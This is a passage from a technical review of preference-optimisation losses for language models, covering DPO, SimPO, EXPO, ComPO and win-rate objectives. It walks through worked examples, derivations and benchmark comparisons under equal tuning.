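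$$\max(0,\, 1.5-\Delta)\;\sigma\big(-2.5\,(\Delta-1)\big).$$

The top line is a fine-tuning term. The middle line penalises very improbable tokens in the losing response. The function $\text{softplus}(z) = \log(1+e^z)$ is close to zero for negative $z$ and close to $z$ for large $z$, so a token with a probability of 90% adds 0.04 to the average inside the brackets, while one with a probability of 1% adds 21. Afanasyev and Iov include this penalty because losing responses often contain correct grammar and valid partial reasoning, which a model should retain.

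The last line is the preference term, which pushes the responses apart until the winning one leads by 1.5 nats. The term is then zero, and the two remaining terms push both responses up. The preference term pushes the losing response down again only if the lead falls below 1.5 nats.

In the running example, the preference term is 4.5 for both policies, because both have a $\Delta$ of −3. The fine-tuning term is 0.7 lower for policy A. If the losing response's tokens are all equally probable, the token penalty is another 0.06 lower for A. SLIME's total loss is therefore lower for A, almost entirely because of the ordinary fine-tuning term. SLIME's starting ratio of weights would be about 1.1, so in a pair that needs a ratio of 1.2, the winning response's probability would still fall at first.

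Afanasyev and Iov report that SLIME outperformed DPO and SimPO on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard for Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. They used one fixed configuration of each method for all three models, so the comparison doesn't show how well DPO and SimPO would do after tuning. SLIME has eight hyperparameters, which makes it much harder to tune than DPO.

### Weighting individual tokens

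A response-level weight gives a fatal error the same weight as a harmless comma. Token-importance DPO (TI-DPO) instead multiplies each token's log-probability by its own weight before summing. Chen, Wu and colleagues show that this leaves the two incentive weights equal, as in DPO. Token weighting changes the gradients, so it moves the band instead of the ratio.

Suppose a method could identify the tokens the two responses share and give them less weight. In the example, that might shorten the losing gradient from 3 to 2.4 and lower the cosine from 0.8 to 0.6. The band would then run from 0.72 to 2, which includes DPO's ratio of 1.

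TI-DPO didn't achieve this in the Pythia 2.8B runs. Its ratio often fell below the band, its winning responses lost probability, and its average benchmark score was 27.1, close to DPO's 26.9. Reward calibration raised the score to 28.4. Token-level DPO also keeps equal weights, but it adds a penalty to the losing side based on the divergence between the policy and the reference model at each token.

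### What a weaker losing signal costs

A losing response contains information that the winning one lacks, namely what the model should avoid. Yang, Jiang and colleagues work out how much of that information DPO-Shift gives up. They compare one training step with DPO-Shift and one with DPO from the same starting point. Up to positive factors, the winning response's log-probability ends up higher by $(1-f)\,s_w\cdot s_l$, and the margin changes by

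$$(1-f)\big(s_w\cdot s_l - \|s_l\|^2\big).$$

If the gradients overlap, the winning response becomes more likely, but the effect on the margin is negative whenever the overlap is smaller than the losing gradient's squared norm. With a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the gradients overlapped in 71.4% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs, and the effect on the margin was negative in 81.7%.

The middle columns of the table apply this to the example with norms 2 and 3 and a cosine of 0.8. The last two columns give measured MT-Bench scores, out of 10, after training on UltraFeedback.

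| $f$ | Winning response | Losing response | Margin in nats | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.8 | −4.2 | +3.4 | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| 0.95 | −0.6 | −3.8 | +3.2 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 0.9 | −0.3 | −3.3 | +3.0 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.8 | +0.2 | −2.4 | +2.6 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.65 | +0.9 | −1.1 | +1.9 | 6.31 | 6.49 |
| 0.5 | +1.6 | +0.3 | +1.3 | 6.12 | 6.15 |

Both models did clearly worse when $f$ was small, and the implicit reward ranked fewer held-out pairs correctly. The effect of $f$ near 1 is less clear. Llama's score fell by 0.3 between 0.9 and 0.95, to below DPO's, which looks more like noise than a sign of a real optimum. No fixed $f$ beat DPO on Qwen, although raising $f$ from 0.95 to 1 during training brought the score to 7.04.

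How much a weaker signal matters depends on why the developer has losing responses. If they are harmful answers, the training is meant to make them less likely, so a method that lets their probability rise again fails at its purpose. If the winning responses are worse than what the model already writes, as in the case D'Oosterlinck and colleagues describe, protecting their probability isn't worth any loss of margin.

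Training can make the winning responses much more probable without improving what the model writes. With $f = 0.95$, Yang, Jiang and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.5 on held-out winning responses, compared with 19.0 for DPO, a difference of about 1.4 nats in average log-probability per token. At the same setting, neither model scored higher on MT-Bench with DPO-Shift than with DPO. DPO-Shift won direct comparisons with DPO when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge was given the dataset's preferred answer and instructed to reward responses that resembled it.

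## Losses that do without an implicit reward

Changing the incentive weights alters how strongly DPO raises or lowers the probability of each response, but the loss still treats a log-ratio as a reward. Some researchers have tried to drop the implicit reward instead. EXPO starts from the policy that training should produce and designs a loss for it. Win-rate optimisation trains the policy to increase how often judges prefer its answers. ComPO tests small random changes to the model and moves it in the direction of those that help.

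### Preserving a reference model that is already good

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, criticise a family of losses that includes DPO, IPO and f-DPO. Each loss applies an increasing function to the two responses' probability ratios and depends only on the difference between the results. They judge these losses against a policy they call *BT-optimal*, after the Bradley-Terry model, which writes responses in proportion to people's preferences. If 70% of judges prefer one response to another, this policy writes the preferred response seven times for every three times it writes the other.

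The first criticism of this family of losses is that none of them can improve the policy on prompts where the reference model is poor and also leave it unchanged where the reference model is already BT-optimal. Suppose two prompts each have two possible responses, and 70% of the votes on each prompt favour the first response. The reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 70% on one prompt and 40% on the other. The DPO loss depends only on the votes and the log-ratio margin, so both prompts have the same best margin, which is 0.85 nats at $\beta = 1$. Leaving the policy unchanged on the 70% prompt would require a margin of zero, which would also leave it unchanged on the 40% prompt. The general proof uses the same contradiction.

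The table gives the probability of the preferred response at the optimum of each loss. The last two rows are EXPO's losses, explained below, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the reference model.

| | Good reference model | Poor reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 40% |
| DPO, $\beta = 1$ | 84% | 61% |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| EXPO, compositional, $\lambda = 0.05$ | 70% | 69% |
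| EXPO, regression, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 70% | 64% |

In this example, RLHF with the true reward has the same optimum as DPO and would overshoot by the same amount, so the implicit reward is not the cause. Overshooting is a fault if a developer wants the model to give answers in proportion to preferences, but not if they want the best answer nearly every time.

### Moving between the reference model and the preferred policy

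Hu and colleagues' second criticism is about $\beta$, which they want to move the policy smoothly from the reference model to the BT-optimal policy. DPO approaches the reference model when $\beta$ is large, but it puts all the probability on the single best response when $\beta$ is small.

In one test case, the BT-optimal policy gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the reference model gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. DPO's optimum is about 63%, 32% and 5% at $\beta = 1$, and 99.9%, 0.1% and almost nothing at $\beta = 0.1$. As $\beta$ varies, the optimum passes near the BT-optimal policy but never reaches it, because the reference model's probabilities still affect the result.

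At the optimum of any loss that depends on the log-ratio margin, the log of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities equals its value under the reference model plus a constant set by $\beta$ and the votes. The reference model's influence disappears only if this constant is infinite, in which case one response gets all the probability.

If each pair has only one label, DPO doesn't interpolate at all, because its loss has no minimum at any $\beta$. IPO was designed to fix this problem. Hu and colleagues accept that, in practice, DPO models stay closer to the reference model at higher $\beta$, and attribute this to limits on training such as early stopping.

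### EXPO's two losses

The *compositional* loss adds a term for the labels to a term for the reference model:

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The first term treats $\pi_\theta(y_w)/(\pi_\theta(y_w) + \pi_\theta(y_l))$ as the policy's prediction that a judge will choose the winning response. Its average is lowest when the predictions match the judges' votes, which makes the policy BT-optimal. The second term is ordinary fine-tuning on the reference model's responses. Up to a constant, it equals $\lambda$ times the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy. It needs no preference labels, so it can also use prompts from outside the preference data.

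The *regression* loss compares the same prediction, written $p_\theta$, with a weighted target:

$$\big(p_\theta - [\lambda\, p_{\text{ref}} + (1-\lambda)]\big)^2,$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's prediction. The intended target is an average of $p_{\text{ref}}$ and the true share of judges who prefer the response, which is unknown. Replacing that share with 1 for each recorded winner works because the labels average out. For the poor prompt above, the target for the preferred response is 0.88 when it wins and 0.08 when it loses. With 70% wins, the average is 0.64, exactly as intended.

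EXPO computes the predicted preference directly from the policy's probabilities, so it doesn't need DPO's change of variables from reward to policy. Hu and colleagues argue that, as a result, early stopping and similar constraints can't invalidate EXPO's derivation, though they can break DPO's link to RLHF.

EXPO's compositional loss does not break completely with implicit rewards. Its first term can be rewritten as $-\log\sigma(\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l))$, which is CPO's preference term with $\beta = 1$. CPO's other term fine-tunes on the winning responses, while EXPO's fine-tunes on samples from the reference model.

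The second term of the compositional loss can penalise displacement. Policies A and B have the same ratio between their two probabilities, so the regression loss and the first term of the compositional loss are the same for both. The second term penalises an average fall in the probability of the reference model's responses. If the pair's two responses served as the samples, it would favour policy A by 7 nats, or 0.35 after multiplying by $\lambda = 0.05$.

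The regression loss also has a practical weakness on long responses. Its gradient includes the factor $p_\theta(1-p_\theta)$, which is tiny when one response is much more probable than the other. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the starting gradient for the running example's 10-nat gap is about 2,800 times smaller than for a pair with equal probabilities. A model trained with the loss as written, on whole-response probabilities, would learn very little from badly misranked pairs.

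### How EXPO performed

In a test with three responses and one adjustable score for each, only EXPO converged to the BT-optimal policy at a very small $\lambda$. DPO, IPO and f-DPO with the Jensen-Shannon divergence collapsed onto the best response. A second test used two prompts, one with a perfect reference model and the other with a poor one. Only EXPO improved the policy on the second prompt without making it worse on the first. These tests confirm the theorems but provide little evidence about language models.

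Hu and colleagues then trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, starting from a model fine-tuned on the winning responses. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the dataset's winning responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both EXPO losses had higher win rates than DPO and IPO, and EXPO also had a higher win rate than SimPO and KTO. EXPO's answers were somewhat more varied than DPO's. Across 25 samples per prompt, the share of distinct word pairs was 0.35 for the compositional loss, 0.33 for the regression loss and 0.29 for DPO.

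The AlpacaEval 2 experiment tested only EXPO's regression loss, using a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B trained further on UltraFeedback. EXPO's length-controlled win rate was 20.3%, compared with 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. Without the length correction, EXPO and DPO both scored 14.6%.

### Win rate as the measure of a policy

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that a form of win rate is the only evaluation grounded in the preference data. To be grounded, an evaluation must meet two conditions. First, if the policy always gives one response and its opponent always gives another, the policy's score must rise with the probability that judges prefer its response. Second, the score must weight prompts, the policy's responses and the opponent's responses by how often each occurs.

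Together the conditions leave little choice. Any policy is a mixture of policies that always give one response, so its score must be a weighted average of their scores. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi_0}\big[h\big(P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the opponent and $h$ is any strictly increasing function. Setting $h(p) = p$ gives the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy fails the second condition because it counts pairs that the policy might never write.

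The theorem requires the score to be a weighted average, which rules out any score that rewards variety or focuses on the worst answers. This puts win rate at odds with EXPO, because the collapse that Hu and colleagues criticise gives the highest possible win rate. In the example with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the BT-optimal policy beats the reference model 55% of the time, while always giving the best response wins 64% of the time.

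### A lower DPO loss with a lower win rate

Lowering the DPO loss can also lower the win rate. Catastrophic displacement is the simplest case. Zhang and Ranganath also construct an example where this happens even though every response is covered and the judges' preferences are known exactly.

In this example, one prompt has three responses. Judges prefer the first to the second 90% of the time and the second to the third 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, they then prefer the first to the third 93% of the time. The loss compares a response from the current policy with one from the initial model, at $\beta = 1$. The table shows two policies, P and Q, along with DPO's optimum.

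| | First | Second | Third | DPO loss | Win rate against initial model | KL from initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.69 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Policy P | 60% | 7% | 33% | 0.59 | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Policy Q | 56% | 43% | 1% | 0.64 | 70.8% | 0.86 |
| DPO's optimum | 54% | 30% | 16% | 0.48 | 68.6% | 0.61 |

The win rates are calculated from how often each response beats the initial model. The first response wins $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.931 = 0.872$ of the time, the second 0.500 and the third 0.407. Policy P's win rate is then $0.6 \times 0.872 + 0.07 \times 0.5 + 0.33 \times 0.407 = 0.693$. The same calculation for Q gives 0.708, which the paper prints as 0.70. Q has a higher win rate than P and is slightly closer to the initial model, yet its DPO loss is higher.

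The loss measures how well the log-ratios predict the judges' votes. Policy Q has lowered the probability of the third response so much that its log-ratios imply a 97% preference for the second over the third, but the true figure is 60%. Policy P's log-ratios imply a preference of only 15%, which reverses the order. The loss on this pair is nevertheless higher for Q, which exaggerates the correct order, than for P (1.44 against 1.22).

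The example is a weaker objection to standard DPO than it seems. If both responses in each pair came from the initial model, the losses would be 0.84 for P and 0.93 for Q. Both are higher than the initial model's 0.69, so ordinary training would be unlikely to end at either policy. Developers should still choose between checkpoints by win rate, because the checkpoint with the lowest DPO loss may not write the best answers.

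### What optimising win rate costs

RLHF is the version of win-rate optimisation that sets $h$ to the log-odds. The other versions share its main drawbacks, since they also need a separate preference model and fresh responses throughout training. A sampled response is a discrete choice, so developers must also estimate the gradient with an algorithm such as PPO.

Zhang and Ranganath tested this with Pythia 2.8B on OpenAssistant and HH-RLHF. For each dataset, they trained a judge model and used it both to relabel the data and to score the results, so the true preferences were known. They varied the function $h$, the strength of the KL penalty and the preference model used in training. Across the 72 combinations, win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. In 19 of them, the trained model lost more often than it won.

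Training on the true judge instead of a learned approximation did not reliably help. How low the training loss got predicted win rate better than the choice of $h$, penalty or preference model did, so the main obstacle was optimisation. This objective does not penalise benign displacement.

### Choosing a direction by comparison

*ComPO* (2025) introduced a method for pairs whose two responses have similar probabilities. Chen, Chen and colleagues extended it in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026). They call a pair *noisy* if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by at most 3 nats, whether or not the label is right. They first train the model on the other pairs with DPO or another method, then refine it on the noisy pairs with ComPO. The running example has a 10-nat gap, so it would be used in the DPO stage.

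ComPO uses a *comparison oracle*, a test that reports only whether one version of the model is better than another. For each batch of noisy pairs, it works as follows:

1. Add a small random change to the weights of the model's output layer, and repeat this with 1,600 or 1,800 different changes.
2. Count a change as a success if the winning responses' average log-probability rises and the losing responses' falls.
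3. Add up the successful changes, subtract the unsuccessful ones, and discard the smallest entries of the result.
4. Take a step in that direction if more than 20% of the changes succeeded, and otherwise leave the model as it is.

For a single pair and very small changes, the average direction of this sum before the small entries are discarded is $s_w/\|s_w\| - s_l/\|s_l\|$, where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Both gradients have equal influence, as in reward calibration, so the winning response becomes more probable and the losing one less probable however much the gradients overlap.

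The share of successful changes equals the angle between the gradients divided by 360 degrees. In the earlier example with a cosine of 0.8, the share would be only 10%, so ComPO would skip the pair. By this calculation, ComPO trains on a pair only when the cosine is below about 0.31. It therefore avoids displacement on strongly overlapping pairs by not training on them.

The main assumption of the method's convergence theorem is hard to satisfy, because it requires a hidden objective that falls exactly when the oracle reports a success. Suppose one change raises the winning and losing log-probabilities by 3 and 1 nats, and a second lowers them by 1 and 3. Neither change nor its reverse is a success, so the objective must stay the same after both. But together they raise the winning log-probability by 2 nats and lower the losing one by 2, which is a success, so the objective must also fall,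 which is a contradiction. The theorem also covers only a basic version of the method that updates all the parameters.

ComPO's measured effects are small. For one preference pair in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of the preferred response rose from −46.761 to −46.728, and that of the dispreferred response fell from −47.410 to −47.520. In repeated trials on this pair and one from Gemma 2 9B, the preferred response's log-probability never fell and the dispreferred response's never rose. ComPO is designed to produce this behaviour, but two pairs are too few to show how often displacement occurs across a dataset.

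The next table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. ComPO used only 100 noisy pairs.

| Starting model | DPO, all pairs | DPO, without noisy pairs | The same, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

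Leaving out the noisy pairs made little difference, so the gains come from the ComPO stage. The gain for Mistral Instruct is probably overstated, because its 26.2% matches the best of five runs reported elsewhere in the paper. Those runs averaged 25.0%, less than a point above DPO. The model's Arena-Hard score fell from 14.4% to 10.5%. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that shorter answers may explain the drop, since Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length. ComPO also raised the length-controlled win rates of three SimPO models by 0.8 to 2.1 points.

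The 2026 extension generates new responses during training to estimate how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and takes smaller steps as that distance grows. It also revisits batches that passed the 20% test. For Gemma 3 4B, the length-controlled win rate was 38.3% with DPO, 40.0% with the original ComPO and 42.6% with both additions. The three methods ranked in the same order on Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. The new responses need no preference labels, but generating them makes training somewhat more complicated than using fixed data.

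ComPO needs less memory than full DPO training, largely because it changes only the output layer. However, each update takes more computation. An update with 600 random changes took 50 seconds on 30 GPUs, so one with 1,600 would take over two minutes.

### The case for keeping DPO

DPO's defenders can accept much of this criticism and still prefer a single supervised loss on fixed data. Zhang and Ranganath consider RLHF better in theory but DPO easier to optimise. They note that DPO shares its optimum with a regularised form of win-rate optimisation, so the mismatch between loss and win rate arises before training reaches that optimum. A developer can partly address the mismatch by measuring win rates at several checkpoints, which takes much less compute than reinforcement learning.

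The EXPO paper's criticisms of DPO are also about models trained all the way to the optimum, while developers usually stop DPO after about an epoch. Hu and colleagues defend training on fixed data as simpler and well suited to prototypes and small budgets, although they offer EXPO as the better loss for it. ComPO's results depend on first doing most of the training with DPO or SimPO.

This defence is strongest when many different answers are acceptable and some displacement does no harm. It is much weaker for cases like the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, where DPO made models comply with more unsafe requests. Win rates on ordinary prompts might not reveal that failure.

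## Comparing the losses under equal tuning

Published scores for the same loss on similar models often differ by more than the gains reported for new losses. For versions of Llama 3 8B already tuned for chat, DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 32.6% in the ComPO experiments and 47.2% in the AlphaPO experiments. Within the AlphaPO paper, DPO scored 8 points higher when a different reward model chose the preferred and rejected responses.

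Tuning effort also varies, and usually favours the new method. In *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) list three values of $\beta$ for DPO, the lowest being 0.01, but 24 combinations of $\beta$ and target margin for SimPO. In a wider search, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO did best at lower values, 0.003 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B. Some baselines may also be reused from earlier papers. In their main results, Liao and colleagues report DPO and SimPO scores for Mistral that are identical to those Meng and colleagues published in 2024.

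The choice of measure can change the size of the gap between two losses. AlpacaEval uses a language model as judge, and such judges tend to favour long answers. In one comparison by Liao and colleagues, SimPO beats DPO by 20 points in raw win rate but by only 10 after correction for length. Xiao and colleagues note in their survey that DPO models can exploit both length and style as shortcuts to a high reward, and correcting for length does not correct for style.

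### Eight losses under one protocol

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses using the same starting models, data and search procedure. For the chat experiments, they fine-tuned each base model on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations, then ran preference training on about 61,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. They tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each loss, usually with three or four learning rates, and kept the best result. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days.

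ORPO and its pointwise counterpart ASFT needed changes to fit this protocol, because they normally combine fine-tuning with preference training and have no $\beta$. The researchers moved fine-tuning into a separate stage and multiplied the log-odds by $\beta$. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B, separating the stages raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate from 14.8% to 24.1%, just above DPO's 23.4%. ASFT's rose only from 14.5% to 16.4%.

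In the main chat experiment with the same model, tuning $\beta$ added a further 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries, it raised ASFT's win rate by 43 points, to 87%. If the researchers had left $\beta$ at 1, ASFT would have seemed to fail at a task on which every loss performs well.

The table gives the best result for each loss. The summary column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the model's summary to a reference, and the chat columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The mathematics columns cover Qwen2.5 models trained on pairs of worked solutions and give their average accuracy on six benchmarks, which doesn't depend on an AI judge.

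| Loss | Summaries, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 3B | Chat, Llama 8B | Maths, Qwen 7B | Maths, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pairwise* | | | | | |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| *Pointwise* | | | | | |
| APO-zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
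| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

Several advantages reported in the papers that introduced these losses disappear under equal tuning. Cal-DPO no longer beats DPO by more than 0.2 points on any of these tasks, and it trails by 3.6 points in the larger chat experiment. NCA looked far better than DPO for reasoning in its original tests, but here it scores about 2 points lower at both sizes, on mathematics pairs from the same collection that the NCA researchers used.

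### Where pairwise losses do better

On chat with Llama 8B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one. The two groups' averages differed by 5.1 points, while the four pairwise losses were within 1.5 points of one another. Four losses picked at random from the eight would be the top four only 1 time in 70. Mistral 7B showed the same separation on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

The pairwise losses also beat the pointwise ones with Kimi K2.5 as the judge. On MT-Bench with Llama 8B, they scored between 5.22 and 5.52, while the pointwise losses scored between 4.96 and 5.16. The gap remains when each loss's best three settings are averaged, with every pairwise loss at 25.7% or higher and every pointwise one at 22.8% or lower. The ranking within the pairwise group is much less certain. ORPO has the highest single chat score, but the average of its best three settings is the lowest of the four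 pairwise losses.

Changing from a log-ratio to an odds ratio had no consistent effect, so Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice between pairwise and pointwise losses matters more than the choice of reward. But the eight losses also differ in other ways. A cleaner test keeps the reward the same and changes only how the loss uses it. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran this test on the mathematics data with AlphaPO's reward and with the forward-KL reward from f-DPO. ORPO and ASFT provide a third matched pair.

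| Reward | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio | 29.7 | 29.0 | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | 29.5 | 29.2 | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | 26.7 | 26.4 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise version is ahead in all six comparisons, and the gap is larger at 14B. But a poor reward can lower the score more than a pointwise loss does, which limits the claim that the reward is secondary. At 14B, a pairwise loss with the forward-KL reward scores 28.4, well below the pointwise loss with an odds ratio. The researchers also didn't compare DPO with the simple pointwise loss that uses the same log-ratio, which would be the most direct test of the implicit reward.

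The gap is small or absent on easy and hard tasks. On summaries, seven of the eight losses exceed 90%. On chat with Llama 3B, the group averages differ by only 0.5 points after correction for length, but pairwise losses still lead by about 1.5 points in raw win rate and on Arena-Hard.

The amount of prior fine-tuning also matters. All the losses needed at most 10% of the UltraChat data to reach 95% of their full score. With 3% of the data, ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO, while DPO and IPO remained ahead. A paper that used a poorly fine-tuned starting model could therefore report a different ranking.

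### The explanation from prompt bias

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to a prompt's bias, their term for the average reward a model gives to responses to that prompt. Unlike a pairwise loss, a pointwise loss changes when the rewards for both responses in a pair rise by the same amount, so it also trains the model to adjust this average. They argue that the adjustment takes up capacity the model could have used for pairs it still ranks wrongly.

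In the running example, if both rewards rise by the same amount, the simple pointwise loss falls at a rate of 0.07 per unit under policy A and 0.39 under policy B, while the DPO loss stays the same under both. This sensitivity helps a pointwise loss to resist displacement but, according to this explanation, also leads to weaker answers.

To test the idea, the researchers trained tiny networks to score pairs of numbers, and in one condition added a constant to both scores for half the prompts. All the losses were equally accurate without this bias. When it was added, the pointwise losses removed more of it, and the pairwise losses were more accurate in networks with three hidden units. The differences were within the margin of error in networks with one hidden unit and vanished in those with more than four. This resembles the pattern across easy and hard tasks. In the real models, prompt bias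 was higher after pairwise training in Llama 8B, but the results for Llama 3B were mixed.

This evidence is suggestive, but the explanation is hard to refute because it has no independent measure of how difficult a task is for a model. It can fit a gap that grows with model size, as it does in mathematics, by placing the larger model in the intermediate range, or a gap that disappears by calling the task too easy or too hard. A network with three hidden units also only loosely resembles a language model with 8 billion parameters.

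The best-performing settings make it harder to draw conclusions about displacement. Cal-DPO did best on Llama 8B at $\beta = 0.0003$, where its targets for the two log-ratios are +1,667 and −1,667 nats. At that setting, the winning and losing responses have almost equal incentive weights until their log-ratios have changed by hundreds of nats. For policy B, the ratio of the weights would be only 1.01. The best version of Cal-DPO in the sweep therefore does little to hold the winning response's probability in place, so its low score is weak evidence of how far stronger protection would reduce performance.

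The best $\beta$ for DPO on the same model was 0.003, at which a reward margin of 1 requires a log-ratio margin of 333 nats. IPO's best setting has a target log-ratio margin of 500 nats. Under both losses, the gradient with respect to a typical pair's margin stays nearly constant for a long time, which may partly explain why their scores are so close. With such weak penalties, the learning rate and the length of training probably do more than the loss to keep the policy near the reference model.

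### Which losses are equivalent

If some of the losses are the same loss in different notation, we would expect them to score similarly. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) describes an algorithm for checking this. The algorithm breaks a loss into three operations on a margin: adding a term for each response, multiplying by a weight, and applying a function such as the logistic loss. A loss has a standard form if the added terms are differences between scores, the weight depends only on the prompt, and the function is strictly monotone. The algorithm treats losses with the same standard form as equivalent.

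Of 33 methods, 25 have a standard form, with 14 distinct forms among them. Ten methods have DPO's form, including conservative DPO and SPPO. SimPO and ORPO have the same form, as do IPO and an online variant of it. CPO, R-DPO, α-DPO and f-DPO each have their own. KTO has no standard form because its weight varies from pair to pair.

GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, also has none. If a group contains only two responses, with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6, their normalised scores differ by 2. Adding two responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 reduces that difference to about 0.9, although the original two responses and their rewards have not changed.

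Gaikwad describes methods in the same class as algebraically identical, but the classification guarantees only that their losses agree on which of two responses should rank higher. The losses can still have different gradients and lead to different trained models. SimPO and ORPO, for example, are in the same class. Suppose one pair of responses has average token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and another has 0.2 and 0.1. ORPO's log-odds margin is 0.81 for both pairs, while SimPO's margin, before scaling, is 0.12 for the first and 0.69 for the second. The two losses rank the responses the same way but train on them with different strengths. ORPO also has a fine-tuning term, which is why its total loss was lower for policy A in the running example while SimPO's was lower for policy B.

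DPO's own class has similar problems. With unanimous labels, conservative DPO has a finite optimum and DPO has none, so the two don't always fit Gaikwad's claim that equivalent methods share an optimum. SPPO's place in the class is even more doubtful. Gaikwad writes SPPO's margin in the same form as DPO's, but Asadi and colleagues describe SPPO's loss as two squared errors with a separate target for each response. A loss of that kind would distinguish between policies A and B, which DPO can't do.

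CPO's preference term is exactly DPO with a uniform reference model, and SimPO is the limit of AlphaPO as $\alpha$ goes to zero, so a developer who switches between the two in either pair changes only the settings. Losses in the same class of Gaikwad's scheme may differ in more than their settings, and a loss's class doesn't show whether it prevents displacement.

### SimPO and its relatives without length normalisation

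A comparison between named losses can also reflect differences in length normalisation. SimPO, ORPO and ASFT normally use it, while DPO and IPO don't. Gorbatovski and colleagues kept each loss's original setting. Liao and colleagues removed length normalisation from four methods before comparing them with DPO.

One of the four is their own method, RMiPO, so they have an interest in the outcome. RMiPO is SimPO with a target margin that varies between 0.3 and 1.6. The target is smaller for pairs in which the prompt raises the log-probability of the winning response more than that of the losing one. Another is SimPER, which has no constants to tune. Its loss is the geometric mean of the losing response's token probabilities minus that of the winning response's.

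The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for two chat models, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3 8B Instruct, after training on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Length-controlled, Mistral | Length-controlled, Llama 3 | Raw, Mistral | Raw, Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 20.3% | 40.2% | 18.0% | 38.1% |
| SimPO | 30.5% | 42.4% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| α-DPO | 32.0% | 44.4% | 38.4% | 42.6% |
| SimPER | 28.5% | 41.7% | 34.6% | 40.2% |
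| RMiPO | 33.7% | 44.4% | 38.8% | 43.1% |

Without length normalisation, the scores on Llama 3 span about 4 points, and RMiPO ties with α-DPO after correction for length. RMiPO led by 2.5 points when normalisation was included. The gaps on Mistral look larger, but DPO's score there is suspect. The main results in the same paper give DPO 26.8%, and the two figures should match because DPO's formula has no length normalisation to remove.

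The SimPO result conflicts with earlier evidence. SimPO lost 13 points when Meng and colleagues removed normalisation on Mistral Instruct, but here it still scores 30.5% without it. SimPER's score is also hard to interpret. Without normalisation, its reward would be the probability of the whole response, which is about $e^{-98}$ for policy A's winning response and would give almost no gradient. The table is weak evidence for any ranking of the methods, though on Llama 3 it suggests that SimPO's lead over a properly run DPO is small when neither uses normalisation.

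### Whether more probable winning responses mean better answers

None of these comparisons reports how probable the winning responses became, so they don't show whether preventing displacement improves a model's answers. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) found that more probable winning responses, and wider gaps in probability between winning and losing ones, didn't necessarily go with better performance and sometimes went with worse. Higher probabilities were associated with better recall of facts, and slightly lower ones with more varied output, which the paper linked to better performance on new prompts.

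They also found that variety helped only up to a point. Performance began to decline when the total probability of the most likely next tokens shrank, or when the entropy among those tokens fell. A developer can measure both without knowing which response won, and so can track them alongside the winning response's log-probability.

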